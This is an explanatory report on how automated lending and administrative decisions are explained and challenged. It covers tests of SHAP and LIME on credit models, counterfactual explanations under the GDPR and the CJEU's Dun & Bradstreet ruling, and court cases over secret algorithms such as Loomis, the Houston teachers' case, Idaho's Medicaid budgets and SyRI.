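The most detailed public test of these methods on lending models came from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford professors. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) used real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models, ranging from a logistic regression with a few features to a neural network with hundreds. They then took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10% and treated them as refused.

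For every refusal, five companies that sell explanation software each named four features that had led to it. The researchers did the same with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. They looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features, and checked whether the model accepted that person. If those features drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicant too. In a separate test, they changed the four features, in the refused applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the applicant's predicted risk fell below 10%. They also ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

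The averages below cover the SHAP tools that ranked features from the largest positive value down:

| | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refusals reversed (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals reversed (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

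LIME did only slightly better than chance on the complex models. More than a quarter of the time, the model would have accepted someone who matched the rejected applicant on all four features LIME named. This is strong evidence against using LIME to write notices for complex models, at least as these companies and researchers set it up. LIME did far better on the logistic regression, which is much closer to the straight line that the method assumes.

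Small decisions about how to use SHAP also had large effects. A SHAP value is negative when a feature lowered the applicant's predicted risk. Some tools ranked features by the size of their values and ignored the sign, so they could cite a feature that had helped the applicant, such as a long and spotless payment record, as a reason for the refusal. On the complex models, 24% of lookalikes were accepted with the worst of these tools, compared with at most 6% with any tool that kept the sign. A lender that says only that it "uses SHAP" has therefore left out an important detail, which is whether its tool keeps the sign.

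Even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. It may still have identified the right features, because many of the applicants were far above the 10% threshold, and any four features in a model with hundreds can have only a limited effect. Even so, the result means that a notice with four reasons may leave out most of what counted against an applicant.

The tools that did well often gave similar results, and much of the remaining difference disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. One tool might identify mortgage payments that were 30 days late and another those that were 60 days late, although both indicate mortgage delinquency. Lenders usually group features this way before they write to applicants, so the differences may matter less in practice than they seem to. However, a broad enough category can hide the specific reason that the law requires.

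The study is limited because its models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender's own models would. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask the descriptions of some features, so they could not test how lenders turn features into the words on a notice. The results show which tools picked relevant inputs, but a lender could still describe those inputs badly, as Earnest allegedly did with a much simpler model.

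The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported the work, and the software companies took part in the tests. The researchers published the results without linking them to particular companies, which makes it harder for a lender to use the study to choose a product.

### Tests that disagree

For the logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on lookalikes but worse at reversing refusals, so a lender could call either method more accurate, depending on which test it used.

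Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect conflicts like this. They examined three common measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model. "Infidelity" measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the model's output when its inputs change. "Sufficiency" measures whether the named features are enough to support the prediction by themselves, much as the lookalike test does. "Comprehensiveness" measures how far the prediction falls without those features, which is closer to the test of reversed refusals. They show that for any two of these measures, there are decisions for which each measure gives a different explanation the better score.

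They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough without specifying what the explanation claims. Saying that four factors were enough to cause a refusal is different from saying that the applicant would have been approved without them. The CFPB's 2022 footnote is weak on this point. A lender told to validate its explanations could choose a measure that its method passes, and an examiner could choose one that it fails.

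Shanklin and colleagues also show how dividing joint effects can keep a serious problem out of a notice. For example, a short credit history and high credit use might raise an applicant's risk score by 4 units, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Wells Fargo method, a version of SHAP that fills gaps with values from a single reference profile, splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 units each. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

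But correcting either of the two factors behind the joint effect would remove all 4 units, more than she could gain by fixing either problem named in the notice. If her high credit use were a mistake in her file, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

An alternative to SHAP is to rank each factor by how much the score would improve if that factor alone changed, but this can miss factors that lowered the score. For example, a model might apply a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one would change nothing, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor, even though together they caused it. SHAP would at least divide the penalty between them. That makes it a reasonable compromise, but its mathematical properties do not show that it finds what Regulation B means by a principal reason.

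Retraining could cause further disagreement. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across 100 credit card default models trained from different random seeds, and warns that lenders could face compliance problems if explanations vary significantly whenever they recalibrate a model. The new model may use the data differently, so a changed reason is not always an error. But two applicants with identical records, refused a month apart, might find it hard to understand why their letters gave different reasons.

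### Whether lenders should use simpler models

Some researchers think lenders should avoid these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that a post hoc explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She also rejected the common belief that accuracy requires complexity, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which would include most credit records.

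Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) takes the opposite view. Zest AI has a clear interest in the outcome because it sells machine-learning models to lenders and explains them with methods based on Shapley's work. The paper argues that even simple credit models use dozens of features, and that lenders already find the reasons for these models' decisions by computer rather than by reading an equation. It also argues that interpretable models almost always give up significant accuracy, which leads lenders either to lend to people who cannot repay or to refuse people who would have.

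Zest AI is right that a readable model does not remove every difficulty. Even a plain scorecard can produce a different main reason under each of the CFPB's two methods, because the lender still has to choose a comparison group. But an additive scorecard has no joint effects between variables and does not need to be approximated, and a lender can benefit from this without settling the arguments about SHAP.

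The company's argument about accuracy is less convincing. It reports that switching to more accurate models has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing defaults. That would be a large benefit, but the comparison is with lenders' older models, while Rudin's claim is about the best interpretable model that someone could build from the same data. The FinRegLab study does not settle the matter either, because the researchers did not evaluate the value of inherently interpretable models.

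Zest AI also maintains that its methods are not approximations, and that the CFPB's criticism applies to methods such as LIME. This is partly correct, because researchers have developed an algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. For complex models in general, though, Blattner and Spiess describe exact calculation as infeasible and the usual software as an efficient approximation. An exact calculation also depends on its reference group. In the example with debt and the thin file, both sets of shares are exact, but they give different main reasons.

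To support its own explanations, Zest AI replaced the features behind each stated reason with values from approved borrowers and ran the model again. The applicants' scores improved by an average of 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and the reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. This is a useful basic check, because a reason that made no difference to the score would be wrong.

However, this test is fairly easy to pass, because a refused applicant's score would improve if many of her features were replaced with an approved applicant's, including some that were not principal reasons for the refusal. Zest AI does not report how much scores improved when it replaced features it had not named, or features chosen at random, as the FinRegLab researchers did. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether the notice left out more important features.

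The two camps overlap more than the argument suggests. Zest AI cites Agus Sudjianto as a proponent of interpretable models, but he also helped develop Wells Fargo's Shapley-based method, for which the bank later filed a patent application.

A lender could answer much of this for its own customers by training the best interpretable model it can alongside the complex one and comparing their errors. If the two are about equally accurate, the complex model has little benefit to justify giving reasons that are harder to verify. If the complex model is much more accurate, rejecting it would mean refusing credit to some people who would have repaid, and a clearer letter explaining the refusal would do little to make up for that.

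## Counterfactual explanations under European data protection law

A lender can also explain a refusal with a counterfactual, for instance by telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been using 10% of her credit limit instead of 70%. A counterfactual is easier to check than a SHAP value, because anyone with access to the model can change the figure and run the application again.

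In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a national court could find a counterfactual explanation clear enough for a person harmed by an automated credit assessment. The CJEU did not require companies to use such explanations, and it left open how much else they would have to disclose.

### How the search works

In a 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works.

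The software looks for an altered version of the applicant's data that gets the result she wanted and differs as little as possible from the original. It does this by minimising:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, and y′ is the target, the output she needed. The squared term penalises outputs that miss the target. The last term, d, measures how far x′ is from her real data. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. The software starts with a low λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

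Distance is awkward to measure, because nobody can directly add years to percentages. Wachter and her colleagues divided the change in each feature, k, by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes, rather than the sum of squared changes, tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features. These are much easier to read than a list of forty small changes.

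The output of a model built from decision trees changes in jumps, so the usual methods for minimising smooth functions work badly on it. Software for these models may instead try many altered applications and keep the passing one that is closest to the original.

Counterfactuals can reveal joint effects that SHAP obscures. For example, the Wells Fargo method left the combination of a short credit history and high credit use out of a notice that gave two reasons. A counterfactual search would show that correcting either factor removes the whole penalty.

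### Five ways to gain 30 points

The applicant in the scorecard example scored 60 points and needed 90. Suppose she is using 70% of her credit limit, her accounts are three years old on average, and four lenders have checked her file in the past year. She would gain 5 points for every 10 percentage points she cut from the share of her credit limit she uses, 5 for each year added to the average age of her accounts, and 10 for each fewer check.

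Suppose also that the median absolute deviations are 25 percentage points for utilisation, three years for account age and one inquiry. At least five changes would have got her exactly 90 points:

| Change | Points gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 9 years old instead of 3 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation of 30%, and accounts 5 years old | 20 + 10 | 2.3 |
| Utilisation of 10% | 30 | 2.4 |
| Utilisation of 30%, and three inquiries | 20 + 10 | 2.6 |
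| One inquiry instead of four | 30 | 3.0 |

All five are true. The formula selects the top one, so the lender would tell her she should have opened her accounts six years earlier. That change is statistically small, since many people have accounts that old, but she can make it only by waiting.

The lender could tell the software to hold account age fixed, and the smallest change would then be to cut her utilisation to 10%. It could also get that answer by measuring typical differences in another population. If the median absolute deviation for account age were two years instead of three, the change at the top of the table would have a distance of 3.0, and cutting utilisation would rank first. Lenders have similar freedom when they choose a reference group for SHAP.

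Wachter and her colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals. This applicant could then choose the change that suited her. She could also use the three lines that each change a single factor to work out how the scorecard weighs them: one fewer inquiry would raise her score as much as two more years of account age or a drop of 20 percentage points in utilisation. She might find that useful, but the lender might consider it a trade secret.

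### When the GDPR requires an explanation

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions to the GDPR's Article 22 ban on fully automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask about the logic involved.

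These rules were hard to apply to credit scoring because one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision. A credit agency could argue that it had made no decision, while the bank that refused the loan might not know how the agency had reached the score. The CJEU largely resolved this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The person can therefore ask for an explanation from the agency, which is the company able to give one.

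A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola challenged such arrangements, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in April 2023. It found that human review of some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It ordered the companies to tell drivers about the factors behind several kinds of automated decision and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

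For a driver accused of fraud, a list of factors is probably more useful than a counterfactual. To show that he did nothing wrong, he has to know what the software treated as suspicious. He would learn less from being told that cancelling three fewer trips would have saved his account.

Neither SCHUFA nor the Dutch cases settled how detailed an explanation had to be across the EU. Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to one, since the word "explanation" appears in its introductory recitals but not in Article 15 or 22. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued in 2017, with Luciano Floridi, that no such right existed.

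### The €10 phone contract

The dispute that settled this question began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which indicated that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had already told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached her score.

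That ruling became final, but CK still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court found strong signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK was false. The information included a score indicating very good credit, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month. A counterfactual based on that score would have been useless, because she should already have passed with it.

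The court appointed an expert to list what the company had to disclose. The expert wanted CK to get the formula and enough of the inputs to recalculate her score. To let her check that the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion advising the EU judges, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) adds that this list was to cover at least 25 comparable people, without hiding their identities.

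The Vienna court doubted that it could order all of this, and it referred the case to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA, then ruled on the Vienna court's questions on 27 February 2025.

### What the EU court held

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The judges based this mainly on the right to contest a decision, which people could not use properly without understanding the reasons for it.

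In paragraph 59, the judges ruled out both handing over an algorithm or other complex formula and describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. In paragraph 61, they added that a company must explain its system even if it is complicated.

The judges did not go through the expert's list item by item, but their reasoning covers some of it:

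| What the expert wanted CK to receive | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data used to calculate her score | She must be able to understand which data the company used |
| The mathematical formula | Not sufficient by itself |
| The value she received for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | No specific ruling |
| Other people's scores, for comparison | An authority or court must weigh her interests against theirs |

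Paragraph 62 describes a counterfactual explanation, though it does not use the term. The judges wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. They did not mention a search for the smallest change, so a company could follow this paragraph by reporting any relevant variation, including several at once.

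The judges allowed the Vienna court to accept a counterfactual explanation without requiring it to, and the words "inter alia" allow other kinds of explanation. The judges also limited the remark to profiling "such as that at issue", so it is weaker support for using counterfactuals to explain other kinds of decisions, such as closing a driver's account.

It is less clear whether a counterfactual would be enough by itself. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, told clients that for credit scoring it "may be sufficient" to explain how different data would have changed the result. But paragraph 62 is about whether an explanation is transparent and intelligible, and a company could meet that standard while leaving out information CK was entitled to.

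The rest of the judgment suggests that she was entitled to more, because she had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and a counterfactual mentions only the data it changes. The judges also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the profile that led to the refusal, rather than the "equal weighting" result it had sent her. A company would therefore be safer giving a counterfactual with a list of the data it used and a short description of its method.

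It is also uncertain how much a company must disclose about the role of each item. Richard de la Tour thought it should describe its criteria and their weighting. The judges did not repeat the point about weighting, and paragraph 61 requires only that the person can understand which data the company used. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union adds "and how they have been used", but it is not an official statement of the law. Even so, a company would find it hard to explain the principles it applied without indicating roughly what counted most.

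### Trade secrets and checking the answer

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

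Richard de la Tour expected few serious conflicts because companies do not have to give people their algorithms. Arthur Cox advised companies to prepare simple explanations so that they would not need to disclose technical details. A single counterfactual suits this strategy because it reveals little about the model.

Data Protection Report, a legal blog, was more doubtful about the procedure. It asked which authority would be responsible for a global business, how that authority would keep the secret safe, and whether it would have the expertise to understand what it received. It also questioned how a company could appeal against a disclosure order.

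Checking a counterfactual should take less expertise than checking most other explanations. An authority with access to the model could enter the altered data and see whether the result changed. It would also have to confirm that the company had used this model for the original decision, which is where CK's case seems to have gone wrong.

CK could not do this check herself. Richard de la Tour argued that people must be able to verify that the information they receive is accurate and that the stated method led to the result. The judges did not adopt that test. They held that the right to check one's personal data comes from the general right of access in Article 15, and they required the company to explain what it actually did. A person who suspects that an explanation is false may therefore have to rely on an authority or a court to find out.

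### Decisions since the judgment

An Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025. According to Rijo, it ordered a credit agency to supply, within four weeks, information that complied with the CJEU's interpretation.

The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty under Article 22 in August 2026, when it fined Uber almost €825 million. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law. The authority acted after complaints from 171 French drivers and examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud and permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low.

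The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of both Article 22 and Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when they collect their data. A better explanation might have avoided the Article 13 breach, but it would not have been enough for Article 22, because the authority thought a human should have reviewed the decisions to remove drivers before they took effect. Uber is contesting the fine.

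None of these authorities accepted a particular counterfactual as sufficient, so the method's main legal support is still the CJEU's permissive remark.

A complaint in Sweden could test how counterfactual explanations apply to mortgage rates. Data Protection Report notes that the campaign group noyb complained to the Swedish authority about how Swedbank answered a request for information on its mortgage rates. A rate can take many values, so there is no single result to reverse. The bank could still tell a customer that her rate would have been 0.3 percentage points lower with a larger deposit, which would fit the CJEU's wording about variations in the data. The CJEU has also received a question about the related right to an explanation in the EU AI Act.

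### Whether counterfactuals mislead

A company can hide an embarrassing factor by choosing a counterfactual that does not mention it. The data that the Vienna expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose included date of birth, address and sex. If a scoring model gave women fewer points than men, a company could truthfully tell a woman that she would have passed with a different address, without mentioning that she would also have passed as a man.

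The duty to let people understand which data the company used only partly solves this problem. A woman whose sex decided her case would learn that the company used it, but not that it changed the result. The company could fix this by reporting, for each item of data, whether any other value for that item alone would have changed the result. This would be far more informative than the single closest counterfactual, and it would remove most of the company's freedom to choose which counterfactual to report. However, it would miss factors that matter only in combination, and it would reveal more about the model.

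Counterfactuals can also mislead people who treat them as advice. Suppose the applicant with 60 points learns that she would have passed with a utilisation of 10%, and takes out a consolidation loan to pay down her cards. She gains 30 points for lower utilisation, but loses 10 for the new loan inquiry and 5 because the loan lowers the average age of her accounts from three years to two. She now has 75 points, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was accurate about the model, but it applied only if nothing else in her credit record changed.

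The lender might also retrain the model or raise the pass mark before an applicant reapplies. It could reduce both problems by excluding impossible changes, accounting for likely side effects and warning the applicant that following the explanation does not guarantee approval.

These problems matter less for the purpose the CJEU emphasised, which was helping people contest a decision already made. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show four inquiries instead of one. The applicant would learn from a counterfactual about inquiries that the error had led the lender to refuse the loan and that she should correct it. If the lender instead gave her a counterfactual about account age, she would have no particular reason to check the inquiries. She could still find the error by requesting a copy of her data, but she would not know how important it was.

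Another objection is that counterfactuals may not work for the most complex models. Data Protection Report warned that producing them for a "black box" could take a lot of time and resources, and that the explanations might still be only approximate. Time and resources could be a real problem for a model that is slow to run. Approximation is less of a concern if the company tests the altered data on the model itself, because the model then either approves that application or does not. The software may miss the smallest change that would alter the decision, but the change it reports would still alter it. If the company ran the search only on a simplified copy of its model, the reported change might not alter the real model's decision.

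Counterfactuals are weakest at explaining a system's general logic. A person might know what would have changed her own result without knowing whether the model uses sensible factors or treats her differently from other people. Counterfactuals from thousands of customers could show a pattern, but each customer sees only her own.

A full account of the logic may not help people either. Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explaining AI's role in credit decisions, in which participants who were told more about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. This supports the CJEU's refusal to treat a complete algorithm as an explanation, but it does not show that a counterfactual is better than, for example, four well-chosen reasons.

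A refused applicant would probably benefit most from receiving both the American list, which would show what counted against her, and the counterfactual, which would show how far she was from approval. Each would take only a few lines, and a lender that had computed one could usually produce the other from the same model.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version would have listed the cases in which companies may use automated decisions, instead of starting from a ban. It would also have let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision.

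Member states resisted these changes, and the early compromise that EDRi described dropped them. The member states' negotiating position cannot become law without the European Parliament's agreement, and Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected Parliament to settle its own position in February. In its *Ranking*, noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's provisions on data protection and online privacy.

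If lawmakers narrowed the right of access in Article 15, people could find it harder to get explanations, even if Article 22 stayed the same. *Digitaler Omnibus* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the rules. According to Rijo, the provisions that replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026 let companies make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender therefore no longer has to fit an automated refusal into one of the three exceptions, while a lender in the EU still does.

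## Formulas and code in challenges to automated decisions

The CJEU held that a formula alone would not explain a decision to the person it affects, but people who challenge a decision often want the formula so they can look for mistakes.

People who challenge automated decisions ask for different amounts of information. Some want to know which factors counted and how heavily. Others want to recompute their own result, which requires the rules and all the data used. A few want to inspect the code, since a programmer may have made an error that no description of the system would mention. Courts have been most willing to disclose the factors and most reluctant to release code.

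In the United States, most challenges to public bodies rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Judges have applied this right quite differently in cases about a prison sentence, a teaching job and a care budget.

### A sentence with secret weights

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation.

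Loomis could see his scores and the answers recorded for him on 21 questions, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). Northpointe, the developer, treated the weights and the calculation method as trade secrets. Loomis argued that without them he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected, without dissent, Eric Loomis's argument that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS risk scores because the formula was secret. The court reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers used to produce the scores and dispute the scores with other evidence, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same assessment he had. It also relied on the judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

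The justices did set conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge in writing that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. It must also mention that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

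Checking the answers would show whether someone had recorded 12 arrests for Loomis instead of two, but not whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The written warnings that scores can be wrong don't solve this problem, because they don't help a judge work out whether Loomis's score is wrong.

The justices had the same difficulty with gender. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated gender as a cause of crime, and the state replied that the tool only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Because the method was secret, the justices could not tell who was right, but they approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

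The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. That decision accepts a partial explanation for a limited purpose.

### Scores that teachers could not reproduce

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS. It estimated each teacher's effect on her students by comparing their progress with the state average, then divided by the standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

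teacher's index = estimated effect ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher with an estimated effect of −2.4 and a standard error of 1.20 would have an index (the effect divided by the standard error) of exactly −2, which is in the second-lowest category. With a standard error of 1.19, her index would be −2.02, which is in the lowest. The difference mattered because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

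The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to each teacher, with the share of each student's instruction that teacher was responsible for. SAS would not show its algorithms or software to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district admitted that teachers would not be able to recalculate their own scores.

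In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out the teachers' claim that this procedure was unfair. He relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest their urine samples because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that the controllers were entitled to run their own tests, and the judge agreed with the teachers that they likewise had to be able to check their scores.

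Reproducing a score required far more than knowing the factors, and even the code might not have been enough. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' students, and the district had acknowledged that correcting one teacher's information could change everyone else's score. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but could not reproduce the scores.

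The judge wrote that if a public body bases high-stakes decisions on algorithms too secret to allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not conclude that SAS had to disclose its secrets.

Like Wisconsin, the district argued that the score was only one factor in its decisions. The judge didn't believe this, because the district had targets for removing teachers with low scores. The main difference between the two cases is whether the court thought the score had affected the outcome. That distinction is reasonable, since a person has less need to check a score that changed nothing, but it fits Loomis's case less well than the Wisconsin justices suggested. At sentencing, Loomis's judge gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons, and he said it made no difference only after Loomis had challenged it.

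The Houston ruling has limits too. The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Teachers could therefore insist on a correct calculation but not on a good method. The case also never went to trial, because the two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

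### Idaho's care budgets

People who challenged an automated decision got the most access in Idaho. The state's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, and software calculates an annual budget from them. When the state cut many of these budgets in 2011, it called the reasons trade secrets and refused to disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the people who sued.

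For one woman, known as K.C., the software's formula started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. It then made similar adjustments for her other needs. Anyone could follow this arithmetic, but K.C. could not tell from it why her budget was lower than the previous year's or whether the amounts were right.

The court addressed the first of these gaps by rejecting three versions of the state's notice. The third was close to acceptable, but it let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities, apparently without explaining how she had verified it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that she had to state what she had relied on, because otherwise the person could not dispute it.

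The second gap took much more work to expose, because the formula would have looked the same if the state had built it on perfect records. The state started with records for 3,512 people when it built the software, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it could use only 733. Its own staff estimated that the software set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. Before the state stopped offering human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The judge held that the software was unreliable enough to violate due process.

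The parties also disputed access to the booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers in advance. The judge thought the risk of error was more important, because assessors had to copy scores by hand from more than a dozen pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He ordered the state to plan for participants to see and use the parts they needed, and suggested a protective order to restrict what they could do with those parts.

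In June 2016 the judge approved a partial judgment that the parties had agreed to, also titled *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). It lets any member of the public inspect and copy the state's budget models, software, spreadsheets and underlying data. Because the state agreed to this access, the judge never had to decide whether the Constitution required it.

The argument later resumed over a new assessment tool. The state planned to give participants all their ratings and the scoring key, but not the manual that told assessors how to choose a rating. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), a magistrate judge refused to let the state withhold the manual entirely. Without it, she wrote, the assessment would remain "a black box", and participants could not effectively cross-examine an assessor who insisted that her ratings were correct. She encouraged the parties to agree on conditions for access. Alternatively,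 the state could provide independent assessors who had the manual and could help participants and testify for them.

The manual's owner would not let participants see it under any circumstances, and had already given notice that it would not renew its contract. The court confirmed its ruling in spring 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). It also appointed a special master that year to speed up work on a replacement. In November 2025, nearly fourteen years after the case began, the ACLU said Idaho still had no fair new system.

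### Dutch fraud detection and Italian school posts

In the Netherlands, the government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Nobody had to tell them they had been flagged. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind the system. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection.

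In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found SyRI too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. The two sides disagreed about how sophisticated the software was, and the government had not given the judges enough information to settle the point. The judges counted this against the government, whereas the Wisconsin justices had ruled for the state despite a similar lack of information about how gender was used.

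Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, considered a much simpler task in 2019. The education ministry had used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts. Some were sent far from home or to a level of school they had not wanted, while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. In April the judges held that being unable to understand how the software had allocated the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure. They required public bodies to disclose who made an algorithm, how it reaches decisions, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. They also wanted the formula to come with an explanation that translated it into the legal rule it was applying, so that citizens and judges could understand it.

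In December 2019 the Council of State added that software companies could not rely on confidentiality to avoid this, because by supplying tools for the exercise of public power they had accepted the transparency that came with it. The Houston judge took almost the opposite approach, letting the company keep its secrets and putting the whole burden on the public body.

The Council of State described what people had to be able to understand, but did not make a general rule that everyone could have the source code. A lower court had gone further in 2017, when it ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the code of the software that handled transfers between provinces, although the ministry had already supplied a written description.

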